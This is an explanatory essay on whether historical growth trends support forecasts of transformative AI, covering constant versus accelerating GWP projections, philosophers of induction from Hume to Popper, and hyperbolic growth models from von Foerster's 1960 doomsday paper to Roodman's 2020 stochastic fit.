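# Historical trends and precedents as evidence for rapid change and transformative AI

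## Four ways of expecting the past to continue

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, or more. People who forecast its arrival draw on evidence such as the abilities of current systems, the opinions of researchers, and history. The world economy grew very slowly for most of the last 12,000 years and far faster in the last few centuries. Some writers therefore expect growth to accelerate further, with AI as the most plausible cause. Others expect growth to continue at about its current rate, because it has been fairly steady in industrial countries for generations.

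In outline, the argument for rapid change runs like this:

1. Change has sped up over the course of history.
2. It is reasonable to expect long-run patterns to continue.
3. So the coming decades will probably bring faster change than recent decades did.
4. Most people assume that things will go on roughly as they are.
5. So most people underrate how much will change.

Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, uses the core of this argument to answer an objection. The objection is that AI able to automate scientific research might imply growth of 100% a year or more, whereas the world economy has grown by a few per cent a year for more than two centuries, and "the world simply doesn't change that fast". Karnofsky finds this reasonable, and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts that put transformative AI in 2036 or earlier. But he replies that two centuries is a short part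 of economic history. Growth has mostly accelerated over that longer history, and extending the acceleration gives very rapid growth within decades. He sees this as a reason not to demand extraordinary proof from forecasters of transformative AI, though he warns against putting much weight on the projection itself.

The objector and Karnofsky both expect the past to continue. The objector expects the growth rate to persist, while Karnofsky takes seriously the possibility that it will resume its long rise, so we cannot choose between their views by assuming that patterns continue.

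### What stays the same

Gross world product (GWP) is the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts it at $73.6 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars adjusted for price differences between countries. If its growth rate, the yearly increase as a share of its size, is 3%, there are at least four answers to the question of what GWP will be in 2050 if nothing changes.

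| What stays constant | GWP in 2050 | Growth rate in 2050 | Time to double, and to double again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The level | $74 trillion | 0% | never |
| The yearly increase | $142 trillion | 1.6% | 33 years, then 67 |
| The growth rate | $184 trillion | 3% | 23 years, then 23 |
| The way the growth rate rises with size | $271 trillion | 6.1% | 19 years, then 13 |

Three of these need only school arithmetic. The level stays at 73.6. A constant yearly increase adds 3% of 73.6, or 2.2 trillion, 31 times over. A constant growth rate multiplies 73.6 by 1.03 thirty-one times. In the last row the growth rate depends on the size of the economy, with a "scale effect" of 0.55: the rate varies with GWP raised to the power 0.55. Each doubling of GWP then multiplies the rate by 2 to the power 0.55, or about 1.46, so that an economy growing at 3% grows at 4.4% once it is twice as large. The formula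 that turns this rule into $271 trillion comes later, with the accelerating curve fitted to all of economic history. (It treats growth as continuous instead of yearly. On that footing the constant-rate figure would be $187 trillion, so the comparison survives.)

Each forecast holds one thing steady and lets something else change. A constant level requires growth to fall from 3% to zero immediately, even though it sounds like the purest case of "no change". A constant yearly increase requires the growth rate to halve by 2050. Under a constant growth rate, the yearly increase has to rise from $2.2 trillion to $5.5 trillion. Saying only that things will go on as they have is not yet a forecast, because it doesn't specify what stays constant.

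Growth at a constant rate is exponential and has a fixed doubling time. Roodman's example is a virus whose carriers double in number every week. When the growth rate rises, growth is superexponential and the doubling times shrink. Roodman's GWP series begins at $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE, and growing from there to $73.6 trillion takes about fifteen and a half doublings, or one every 780 years on average. The latest doubling took only from 2000 to 2019. No single exponential curve fits both the long-run average and the latest doubling, which is good evidence that change has sped up, though it leaves open whether it did so gradually or in a few jumps. The latest doubling implies recent growth nearer 3.7% than 3%. Starting from 3.7% would raise the constant-rate forecast to about $228 trillion, halfway to the accelerating forecast, so the result depends on the starting rate as well as on whether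 that rate is assumed to stay constant or rise.

Economists usually assume that growth will continue at a constant rate. Roodman recounts that growth models since the 1950s have emphasised a "steady state" of, say, 3% a year, which agreed with the relatively stable growth per person in industrial countries over the preceding century. This default bears on the last step of the argument, the claim that most people underrate change. Someone who expects growth in equal yearly steps will fall $42 trillion short of ordinary exponential growth by 2050, which is a mistake if growth is in fact exponential. Psychologists call this tendency exponential growth bias and have tested for it in experiments. It could be widespread even if growth never accelerates again. The accelerating forecast is a further $87 trillion above the constant-rate one. An economist who leaves out that difference has not made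 an arithmetic error, and has underrated change only if the acceleration resumes, which is disputed.

### Transformative AI as a historical comparison

The term "transformative AI" is itself defined by comparison with the past. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because "comparable" leaves much to judgement, he added a more detailed definition that a system could meet in any of three ways. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could do the work that made up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages in 2016, at a cost similar to that of human labour. Or it could be a technology centred on AI, such as surveillance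 or autonomous weapons, that drives the transition directly. A system could meet either definition without meeting the other.

How large a change counts as comparable depends, again, on what one measures. Roodman puts GWP at $741 billion in 1820, when the industrial revolution was well under way. One year of 3% growth from 2019 adds about three times that. If one measures the yearly increase in dollars, every ordinary year now exceeds the industrial revolution, and the definition would be trivial. The definition is meaningful only if it refers to growth rates, or to how deeply people's lives and work change. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, chose growth rates. She defines transformative AI as AI that raises GWP growth to about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the current pace, and Open Philanthropy's *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth* starts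 from her definition. At 30%, the world economy doubles in under three years. None of the four forecasts in the table comes near this rate by 2050. Even the accelerating one, which starts from 3%, reaches 30% only in the 2070s.

Readers often take "transformative AI" to mean much less than it does. Staff at Open Philanthropy found that most people who encountered the definition misunderstood it, and partly blamed talk of a "4th industrial revolution". *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) says that AI's effects on business organisations, and even on authoritarian governments' power to watch their citizens, fall far short of Karnofsky's standard.

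Karnofsky also concluded from the comparison that it would be a mistake to dismiss another such transition as unprecedented or impossible, since two have happened in the last 10,000 years or so, one of them within the last 300. This is sound, but estimating a probability also requires a reference class, which is a set of past cases with which to group the present one, and a base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred in that class. Karnofsky's everyday example is the founder who expects a new company to be the next Google. Hardly any start-ups turn out that way, so the founder has to show what makes this one different. For revolutions on the scale of farming or industry, the choice of class is much less obvious. The base rate is 2% per century if we count the last hundred centuries, but one in three if we count only the last three.

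A forecast made from base rates takes the outside view, while one made from the causes and details of the case at hand takes the inside view. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky urged people to check the inside view against the outside view. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020) applies their advice to the world economy. Roodman wrote that a reasonable inside view is that growth will settle at 2.5% a year or less, because population growth is likely to slow or stop by 2100 and because countries grow more slowly as they approach the technological frontier. (Growth of 2.5% a year from 2019 onward would give a gross world product of about $158 trillion in 2050.) For the outside view, he modelled gross world product since 10,000 BCE or earlier to see how growth rates have tended to change over long periods. Objectors who cite two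 centuries of growth at a few per cent a year are also taking an outside view, with a shorter reference class, so calling a forecast an outside view does not show that it uses the right reference class.

### Where the argument came from

The argument from accelerating change is older than the computer. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces it from the American historian Henry Adams through the mathematician John von Neumann to the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge. The paper argues that the dispute over whether AI will transform society is more about the course of historical change than about the technology.

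In *A Law of Acceleration* (1904), Adams estimated that the power the world drew from coal had doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900, partly because a ton yielded three or four times as much power in 1900 as in 1840. As a check, he took the 30,000 horsepower of an ocean steamer in 1905 and halved it every ten years back to 1835, which gave 234 horsepower, accurate enough for his purposes. He also made an early version of the claim that most people underestimate change, complaining that people still based their statistics on the faith that consumption would "continue nearly stationary". He traced this habit to John Stuart Mill's generation, which had expected a stationary period to follow the explosion of new power.

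Adams's evidence did not establish his law, because he had measured a constant growth rate and assumed the acceleration. Doubling every ten years is exponential growth at a constant 7% or so a year. For the growth rate to have risen, doubling must have been slower in earlier centuries, which his statistics didn't cover. He wrote that one could assume any doubling time for the eighteenth century, such as fifty or twenty-five years, since the period mattered little until people admitted the acceleration itself. He also allowed for other outcomes, writing that if the human mind behaved like a vegetable, it must reach its limits of growth.

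Five years later, in *The Rule of Phase Applied to History* (1909), Adams put dates on the law. He divided history into phases of thought and supposed that the length of each, in years, is the square root of the length of the one before. A "mechanical" phase from 1600 to 1900 lasted 300 years, so an "electric" phase would last about seventeen and a half, until 1917, and an "ethereal" phase about four, bringing thought to the limit of its possibilities in 1921. If the mechanical phase ran a hundred years longer, the limit would come in about 2025. Adams deserves no credit for the later date, striking as it looks today, because the square root of a length of time depends on the unit. If he had counted in decades instead of years, the mechanical phase would have lasted 30 units, the next two phases would have lasted about 55 and 23 years, and the limit would have fallen in 1978.

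Von Neumann's contribution survives as a single sentence in an obituary, Ulam's *John von Neumann* (1958). It recalls a conversation about the "ever accelerating progress of technology", which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs as we know them could not continue. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function breaks down, for instance by growing without limit, as some superexponential curves do at a finite date. Ulam reported no data or date. Ulam also recalled that von Neumann knew history in extraordinary detail and extended it into the future much as a mathematician extends a function. By his account, most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War and the events leading to it were correct, but the new calamity he thought extremely likely soon afterwards never came.

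Vinge gave the idea its present form. In the January 1983 issue of *Omni*, he wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own and that history would then reach "a kind of singularity" (quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry). Ten years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) wrote that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, a trend that Ray Kurzweil later generalized into a law of technology.

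Vinge used history differently, to estimate the date, by assuming that hardware would keep improving as it had. He expected a break with the past because minds more capable than human ones would speed up progress, partly by designing still more capable minds. If he was wrong, he thought, the hardware curves would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the design work needed to sustain them, and the runaway would never start. Vinge read von Neumann as having been thinking of normal progress. Vinge thought that normal progress, however fast, would bring only "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

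## When a past pattern is good evidence about the future

Forecasters who expect steady 3% growth and those who expect the growth rate to rise again both infer the future from the past. In 1739 the philosopher David Hume asked what could justify such inferences, such as expecting the next loaf of bread to nourish us because earlier loaves did. Henderson's *The Problem of Induction* reconstructs his argument as a dilemma. The inference assumes that "the course of nature continues always uniformly the same". Logic alone cannot prove this, because a change in the course of nature involves no contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because inferring that nature will stay uniform from its past uniformity already assumes the conclusion. Hume concluded that we expect the future to resemble the past out of habit.

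Philosophers have offered many replies to the problem of induction, and none has won general agreement. The problem matters less when choosing between two growth forecasts, because it counts equally against both. A critic who rejects the accelerating forecast by arguing that the past is no guide to the future must also reject the 3% forecast.

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a more awkward problem for forecasters in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Call a thing "grue" if it is examined before 2050 and is green, or if it is not examined before 2050 and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence fits "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well. But the first implies that an emerald first examined after 2050 will be green, and the second implies that it will be blue. Goodman argued that we can't reject "grue" just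 because its definition includes a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. He defined "bleen" the other way round, as blue before the date and green after it. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would need a date to define green, as "grue if examined before 2050, otherwise bleen". He thought that we prefer "green" because people have used it in so many earlier predictions, which he called its entrenchment.

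Growth curves raise the same difficulty as grue. Output per person in the United States has grown at close to 2% a year for about 150 years, while the growth rate of gross world product has risen over more than 10,000 years. Both can be true of the past because they cover different quantities and periods. They conflict only when forecasters extend both to the world economy of 2050, since one then predicts steady growth and the other predicts faster growth. A forecast that "the pattern continues" is therefore useful only if it specifies which pattern.

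Even the advice to extend the straight line depends on the chart's axis. On a logarithmic axis, exponential growth is a straight line and accelerating growth bends upward. If the axis instead shows GWP raised to the power −0.55, accelerating growth with a scale effect of 0.55 is a straight line and exponential growth bends. Entrenchment favours the constant rate that economists habitually project, but that habit comes from about a century of growth in industrial countries, and the dispute is over whether that is the right period to use.

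### Simplicity, and facts about the subject

Most people's instinct is to choose the simplest curve that fits. Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober, two philosophers of science, gave a justification for this in 1994, using a theorem by the statistician Hirotugu Akaike. A curve with enough adjustable numbers, or parameters, can pass through every data point. Some of the scatter in any data set is noise, though, and a curve that bends to follow noise will predict new data badly. Akaike worked out how much to discount for this:

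AIC = 2k − 2 ln L

Here k is the number of parameters, and L is the probability of the observed data under the best-fitting curve of that kind. A lower score means better expected predictions. Each extra parameter adds 2 to the score, so including it lowers the score only if it multiplies L by more than about 2.7.

A constant-rate curve needs two parameters, a starting level and a growth rate. The accelerating curve adds a third, the scale effect. Over the long record, the third parameter improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. An exponential curve drawn through Roodman's figures for 10,000 BCE and 2019 puts GWP in 1820 at about $62 trillion, more than 80 times his figure for that year. Over 150 years of American output per person, a constant rate already fits well, so a third parameter adds little. The criterion can thus favour a different curve in each period, and it does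 not determine which period to use. A defender of constant growth can also fit the long record with a slow exponential followed by a fast one. That takes four parameters (a starting level, two rates and the date of the break), so it has to fit noticeably better than the accelerating curve to justify the extra parameter.

Akaike's result assumes that new data come from the same process as the old. That is reasonable for another sample from the same mine, but for the world economy in 2050 it is the assumption Hume questioned, that the future will resemble the past.

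John Norton, a philosopher of science at the University of Pittsburgh, doubts that any general rule could distinguish good inductive inferences from bad ones. He thinks an inductive inference is good because of facts about its subject. If some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, we can safely infer that all bismuth does, but we can't infer that all wax melts at 91°C because some samples do. The two inferences have the same form, but samples of an element like bismuth generally share their physical properties, while "wax" covers many different mixtures. One can object that chemists also learned this fact about elements by induction, so Hume's problem of justifying induction applies to it too. Norton accepts that every such fact rests on others, and thinks this is simply how science works.

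His approach is the most useful of these for growth because it shows forecasters which facts to look for. A rising rate would be supported by a feedback loop in which a larger economy supports more people, who have more ideas, which enlarge the economy further. Finding out whether that loop still operates takes economic and demographic research rather than curve-fitting. A constant rate needs a supporting fact too. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that research productivity halves about every 13 years. If that is right, growth has stayed steady only because the world's research effort has doubled about as often, and anyone who extends the constant rate needs a reason to expect that effort to keep doubling.

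### Popper on laws and trends

Karl Popper drew a related distinction between laws and trends in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He was criticising "historicism", the belief that history develops by fixed laws towards a definite end, and Marxism was his main example. A scientific law is universal, so any thread that can carry only one pound will break under two, whereas a trend describes what happened in a particular place over a particular time. In a passage reproduced in Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism*, Popper wrote that even a trend we can explain lasts only as long as certain initial conditions do. For example, he wrote that we should hardly expect Marx's trend towards an accumulation of the means of production to persist in a rapidly shrinking population. Similarly, in the modern debate about growth, Roodman's inside view depends partly on what happens to population.

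The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* sets out his reply to historicists, who argued that if scientists can predict eclipses, they should also be able to predict revolutions. Popper replied that scientific laws give conditional predictions, of the form "if X happens, Y will happen", so predicting Y outright also requires establishing that X will happen. Over long periods, this is possible only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive, as the solar system is and human society is not. History also runs only once. Popper compared it to a single caterpillar, which nobody could watch closely enough to predict the butterfly. The comparison gives both sides of the growth debate a reason for caution. Thousands of years of acceleration should not be treated as a law, but an observer who had seen only the caterpillar would also have been wrong to expect it to stay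 the same.

Extending a trend assumes that its conditions will last, so a forecaster should give some reason to think they will. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy goes further and concludes that trends cannot support predictions of either kind. That seems too strong, since demographers routinely extend trends in death rates with fair success, and Popper himself did not deny that trends have practical uses.

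Popper also suggested finding those conditions by imagining what would make the trend disappear. *Popper's Institutional Turn* (2017) describes how he applied this to scientific progress. Comte and Mill had explained progress psychologically, but Popper pointed out that one could stop it by closing or controlling the laboratories and suppressing the journals. Progress therefore depends on institutions that people can destroy. He accused historicists of lacking the imagination to see how their favourite trends could end. This criticism applies equally to believers in acceleration who cannot imagine it ending and to believers in 3% growth who cannot imagine machines doing the research.

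### Whether anyone can forecast the growth of knowledge

Popper also made a more ambitious argument, that nobody can predict the course of history. The growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and nobody can predict by scientific methods what people will know in the future, because predicting a discovery in full would mean making it now. If the argument works, it rules out any firm forecast of whether transformative AI will arrive.

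Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* finds a fallacy in the second step of Popper's argument. Popper defines future knowledge as knowledge we do not yet have, so it is trivially true that we do not have it. Similarly, a professor could tell a class that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answers to questions whose answers they do not know. That is true of such questions, but it does not show that the exam contains any. The article also mentions a more familiar reply, that people can foresee discoveries in outline. For example, some people early in the twentieth century predicted television without knowing how to build one.

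Forecasting growth requires predicting the rate of discoveries but not their contents. A life insurer can estimate how many customers will die next year without knowing which ones. Similarly, someone can forecast that better technology will raise output per person by 2% next year without knowing any of the inventions involved. This forecast avoids Popper's contradiction because the 2% figure is not itself one of the discoveries.

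The insurer succeeds, however, because there are many deaths, mostly independent of each other, and no single death changes the total much. Past growth in rich countries may be similar, as the sum of a great many improvements. Transformative AI would be different, because a single family of inventions would change the world's growth rate by itself. An average over past discoveries is little evidence about whether one of that size is coming. To forecast it, one has to predict something about what will be discovered, such as what AI systems will be able to do and at what cost. Popper's argument therefore does not undermine ordinary forecasts of rates, but it has some force where one discovery could dominate. It should also make the forecaster of 3% growth less confident, because that forecast is safe only if no such discovery arrives, which is also a prediction about what will be discovered.

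### Extending a trend that nobody can explain

Norton and Popper both ask what causes a pattern. Forecasters often have a clear trend but no good account of what drives it, and they disagree about how much evidence such a trend provides about the future.

Some think a past pattern is worth almost nothing as evidence about the future, because nobody can tell from a chart alone whether a trend will continue. The annualised revenue of the AI company Anthropic grew 300-fold in three years, from about $100 million in 2023 to about $30 billion in spring 2026. Six more years at that pace would bring it to $2.7 quadrillion. World output is about $111 trillion at market prices, and at 3% growth it would be about $133 trillion by then. Both trends are real, but they cannot both continue. Judging which one will change requires knowledge about AI and the economy that is on neither chart.

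Others reply that causal accounts also have a poor record, because they leave so much out. An analyst can correctly see that whatever is driving a trend will run out, but wrongly predict a halt because a different driver then takes over. The mistake is natural, since existing obstacles are concrete and the ways round them have often not been invented yet. AI research went through two "winters", usually dated 1974–80 and 1987–2000, when funding and interest fell. An analyst who followed the funding would have expected progress to stall, yet a chart of the playing strength of chess programs shows no obvious break in either period.

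This second view is right about a common error, but its supporters sometimes overstate what follows from it. We remember trends that continued after people predicted their end more easily than trends that stopped. World population growth is one that stopped accelerating. Its rate peaked in the 1960s, and the population has since grown almost linearly, by roughly a billion people every twelve years. A projection of Spanish output in 2009 from the preceding decade would also have been badly wrong. And a trend made of successive technologies could have long flat stretches between them, because nothing guarantees that the next one will arrive on time.

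One proposed compromise, known as the Lindy effect, is to expect a trend to last about as long again as it has lasted already. If we are observing the trend at a random moment in its life, and it has lasted T years so far, the chance that it lasts at least r more is T/(T + r). By this rule, a constant growth rate that has held for 150 years has an 86% chance of lasting another 25, while an acceleration in growth that has gone on for 12,000 years has a 99.8% chance of lasting the same 25. These forecasts are incompatible. To use the rule, a forecaster must first decide which trend is still going, and that is most of what the two sides disagree about.

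It seems reasonable to give an unexplained trend some weight when projecting it over a period that is short compared with its history, and less weight as the projection gets longer or conflicts with something better understood. When people have measured the cause of a trend, as with births and population, the cause should usually get more weight than the trend itself.

### What believers and sceptics have to assume

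Fisher and Severini call the two camps in the dispute over AI's future "transformationalists" and "skeptics". They identify three questions that divide the camps: whether a non-biological intelligence is possible and whether we could recognise it, how long a stretch of history forecasts should draw on, and whether technological development will be exponential, steady or stagnant. They treat the last question as a race between innovations and bottlenecks. They think science cannot prove an answer to any of the three.

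The long dispute between Ray Kurzweil and the forecaster Theodore Modis is one of the clearest real examples of Goodman's problem, that the same data can support conflicting predictions. Much of the data in Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* came from Modis's research, but Kurzweil saw exponential growth in human progress, while Modis saw the middle of an S-curve, which levels off. Analysts also choose different time frames. Kurzweil extended his trend back to the Big Bang, whereas the economist Daron Acemoglu limited his analysis of AI's economic effects to the next ten years.

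Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument. They must show that non-biological intelligence is feasible and identifiable, that the historical process stays much the same over the long term, and that technology will keep progressing exponentially. Those who call the outcome inevitable must be certain of all three, and Fisher and Severini compare that certainty to faith.

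This criticism is persuasive against inevitability, but less so against the view that transformative AI is merely likely, or likely enough to prepare for. Transformative AI is defined by its effects, so a system that automated research would qualify whether or not philosophers agreed that it was intelligent. A forecaster who relies on what current systems can do does not need to assume anything about the whole of history. The third requirement also fails to distinguish exponential growth from a rising growth rate. Steady 3% growth, the sceptic's usual forecast, is already exponential. Someone who predicts explosive growth must claim that the rate itself will rise, which is a stronger claim than the one Fisher and Severini describe.

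Fisher and Severini say that sceptics need assumptions of the same kind, and that S-curves deserve as much scrutiny as exponentials. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72% of the population, though he presented the figure as notional. In the United States it has since reached about 92%. How much sceptics must assume depends on what they claim. Someone who forecasts 2–3% growth until 2100 has chosen a quantity, a period and a curve, and assumes that the conditions behind that growth will last for decades. Someone who declines to forecast at all, as Fisher and Severini's "strong" sceptics do for the long term, assumes much less. But they have no grounds for confidence that AI will not transform the economy, because that is also a long-term forecast.

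The claim that transformative AI will arrive by 2040 specifies an outcome and a deadline, while its denial covers every other possibility. This is a reason to ask for more evidence before believing the claim than before rejecting it, though how much more depends on the claim's starting probability.

### Five questions to ask of any trend

The questions below apply to any argument from a past pattern. Henry Adams's claim that the power drawn from coal doubled every ten years is a convenient example to try them on.

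1. Which quantity is the trend in, and is it the one the conclusion is about? Adams measured coal power and drew conclusions about the progress of human thought.
2. Which period do the data cover, and would a longer or shorter one give a different answer? His covered sixty years, which is short for a law of history.
3. Which curve does the forecaster extend, and which others fit about as well? Adams measured a constant rate and extended a rising one.
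4. What causes the trend, and will the cause last? Part of the increase came from engines that got more power out of each ton. No engine can extract more energy than the coal contains, so that part had a ceiling.
5. What would show that the trend has stopped? For Adams, a decade or two without a doubling would have been enough. At his rate, coal power would have grown about 4,000-fold between 1900 and 2020. The amount of coal mined grew roughly tenfold, and no improvement in engines could have made up the difference.

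## One accelerating curve fitted to all of economic history

Since 1960, several researchers have fitted a single equation to thousands of years of population or output data to try to measure how growth has accelerated. This equation produces the accelerating forecast of $271 trillion for 2050, but it also predicts that population or output will become infinite on a specific date.

### Why the curve reaches infinity

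Let y be the size of the economy, or of the population, and suppose that

growth rate = s × y^B

where s is a constant and B is the scale effect. The yearly increase is the growth rate multiplied by the size, which comes to s × y^(1+B).

The easiest way to solve this is to follow x = y^(−B) instead of y. If B is above zero, x shrinks as y grows. By the chain rule of calculus, x changes at a speed of −B × y^(−B−1) multiplied by the speed at which y changes, which is s × y^(1+B). The powers of y cancel, leaving −B × s, a constant. So x falls by the same amount every year until it reaches zero, and when x is zero, y is infinite. (This is the straight line that accelerating growth makes on a chart of GWP raised to the power −0.55.)

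The time left is today's x divided by its yearly fall, or y^(−B) / (B × s). Since s × y^B is the current growth rate, this simplifies to

time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

The size of the economy t years from now, if it grows at rate g today, is

y(t) = y(0) × (1 − B × g × t)^(−1/B)

An economy that starts at $73.6 trillion, with an initial growth rate of 3% a year and a scale effect (B) of 0.55, reaches $271 trillion after 31 years. The table compares three values of B for the same initial growth rate.

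| | B = 0 | B = 0.55 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate after one doubling | 3% | 4.4% | 6% |
| First doubling takes | 23 years | 19 years | 17 years |
| Second doubling takes | 23 years | 13 years | 8 years |
| Third doubling takes | 23 years | 9 years | 4 years |
| Time until infinity | never | 61 years | 33 years |

With B = 0, size has no effect on the growth rate, and growth is exponential. With B = 1, the growth rate is proportional to size, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. For an economy growing at 3% today, the doublings would take 16.7, 8.3, 4.2 years and so on. These times sum to 33.3 years, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Any B above zero produces this kind of growth, which is called hyperbolic. Even with B = 0.01, the same economy would reach infinite size in about 3,300 years.

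### The doomsday of 13 November 2026

Von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960), in *Doomsday*, fitted this equation to world population. They began with fruit flies in a milk bottle, which multiply until crowding slows them down, so their growth rate falls as their number rises. People, however, can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population may be better at overcoming its environment, and its growth rate could rise with its size.

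They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and found the curve that came closest to them:

population = 179 billion / (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The exponent is so close to 1 that B is also about 1. The estimates typically lay within about 7% of the curve, an impressive fit for two thousand years of history. The decimal .87 corresponds to mid-November, and 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, quotes the mathematical biologist Joel Cohen, who called the choice of day a joke and noted that the paper gives a margin of five and a half years either way. Roodman suspects that von Foerster and his two coauthors chose the date informally and then fitted the rest of the curve around it.

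The paper defended its bold extrapolation. With the same formula and the population figures of their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The 1960 forecast extended the data by only 4%, so its expected error was about ten years. But the extrapolation was enormous when measured in doublings rather than calendar time. The population had doubled about four times between the year 1 and 1958, and the formula required it to double infinitely many times in the next 69 years. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, calculates that under the formula the population should have been doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025.

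The date has now passed. The World Bank put the world population at 8.06 billion in the middle of 2023, and if it has kept growing by about 80 million a year, there were about 8.3 billion people on that day. The forecast fails even allowing for its margin of error, which runs until 2032. The formula gives 54 billion people for the middle of 2023, and it still gives 21 billion if doomsday is moved to 2032 and the rest of the formula is left alone.

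The forecast's failure is harder to date. For decades, the formula gave slightly lower populations than the figures Roodman compiled. It gives 2.8 billion for 1960, when there were 3.0 billion people, and the real population did not fall below the curve until 1993–94. By 2019 the formula was at 23 billion and the population at 7.6 billion. But the growth rate had already peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and dropped below the formula's rate in about 1975. Someone who checked only the number of people would have thought the formula was doing well for nearly twenty years after that.

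Von Foerster and colleagues had made their forecast conditional on growth continuing as it had for two millennia, and they hoped it wouldn't. They wanted a "peoplo-stat", a control mechanism that would bring the average family down to just over two children. Fertility fell toward that level without any central control, from an average of 4.97 children per woman worldwide in the early 1950s to 2.47 in the late 2010s.

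### How long the population curve really held

*The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions* (Yakovenko, 2025) revisits the question with data from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Yakovenko, a physicist, plotted 1 divided by the population, which should fall in a straight line toward zero if B is 1. He found such a line only between about 1700 and 2000. If extended, it reaches zero in 2030, close to the old date.

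Before 1700 the population followed a much slower curve, which was nearly exponential until about 3000 BCE and then accelerated gently. Extended forward, that curve reaches infinity in 3130. This weakens the argument about Charlemagne and Elizabeth I. On Yakovenko's reading, a forecaster who fitted all the data available in 1700 would have put the date about 1,100 years too late, because the faster curve had barely started. He attributes the change to the industrial revolution and the large-scale use of fossil fuels.

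After 2000 the data bend away from the line and miss zero. Yakovenko's explanation is that the time scale of growth had shrunk to about a human lifetime and couldn't shrink much further. He then modified the formula so that it peaks where it used to reach infinity:

population = C / √((2030 − year)² + 32²)

Here C is a constant. This curve peaks at 8.23 billion people in 2030 and falls to about 5.8 billion by 2062. The United Nations expects world population to peak in the mid-2080s.

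The end of hyperbolic growth is visible in the data, but the early peak is much more doubtful. The modified formula is symmetrical, so it makes the population fall after 2030 exactly as it rose before, and there are no data yet to test that decline. The predicted peak of 8.23 billion already looks too low as well, since at 80 million more people a year the population would have passed it by about the end of 2025. Yakovenko says that a delay of a decade or two would not alter his main findings, which is fair for the end of hyperbolic growth.

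### From population to output

The failure of the population forecast does not settle what will happen to output. People take about two decades to grow up and can have only so many children, limits that don't apply to factories and computers. So economists asked whether the same equation describes the economy, and whether it can be fitted more carefully.

The economist Michael Kremer took the first step, still working with population, in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). He used a series reaching back to 1 million BCE and a theory in which people and ideas feed back on each other. The theory predicts that for most of history the growth rate was proportional to the population, or B = 1. Kremer used the population at each observation to explain how fast it grew until the next, rather than fitting a curve to the dates, so he didn't need to choose a doomsday first. He estimated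 B at 1.03 in one version and 1.22 in another, which stopped in 1960, just before growth began to slow. He also found that among societies with no contact with each other, those that started with more people grew faster, which gives the theory some support independent of the worldwide curve.

Roodman moved from population to gross world product in 2020, on the grounds that output is a better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate. His preferred series has 35 observations from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It starts with 4 million people living on $400 a year each, a standard estimate of subsistence. (How far anyone can trust the ancient figures is a separate problem.)

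His main technical change was to build chance into the equation. Kremer's method allows each observation to miss the prediction by a random amount, but it does not follow what the miss does afterwards. If growth depends on size, a plague that shrinks the economy also slows its later growth, while an early invention brings all later inventions forward. Small accidents can therefore shift the take-off by thousands of years. Roodman's equation carries each shock forward:

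dY = (s × Y^(1+B) + δ × Y) dt + σ × √(Y × Y^(1+B)) dW

The first term is the hyperbolic growth derived above, over a very short time dt. The second allows for a constant rate of depreciation, since knowledge and equipment decay. In the last term, dW is a random step, as likely to be up as down, and σ sets the size of the steps. Roodman chose the square root because it keeps the equation solvable by the same substitution, x = y^(−B). He admits that this choice may make the model misjudge how random history was. He compared his method with Kremer's on simulated histories with a known B. His estimates scattered around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.05, against 0.14 for Kremer's method.

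For the real series he estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, so B is very unlikely to be zero if the model is otherwise right. A version with a constant growth rate fitted far worse. Adding the accelerating term improves the Akaike score, which penalizes extra parameters, by about 60 points.

Output almost always reaches infinity in Roodman's model, although he had hoped that adding chance would make this avoidable. Starting from the output of 2019, half of the simulated futures reach infinity by 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either side of that date. If the equation is right, the chance of never reaching infinity is about 1 in 10^69. That figure is the clearest sign that one shouldn't treat the model's probabilities as real ones.

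The date also depends on which data go in. Roodman fitted the model to four versions of the series.

| Series starts | Data after 1950 | B | Median date of infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 2047 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 2073 |
| 1 million BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 2041 |
| 1 million BCE | every year | 0.52 | 2060 |

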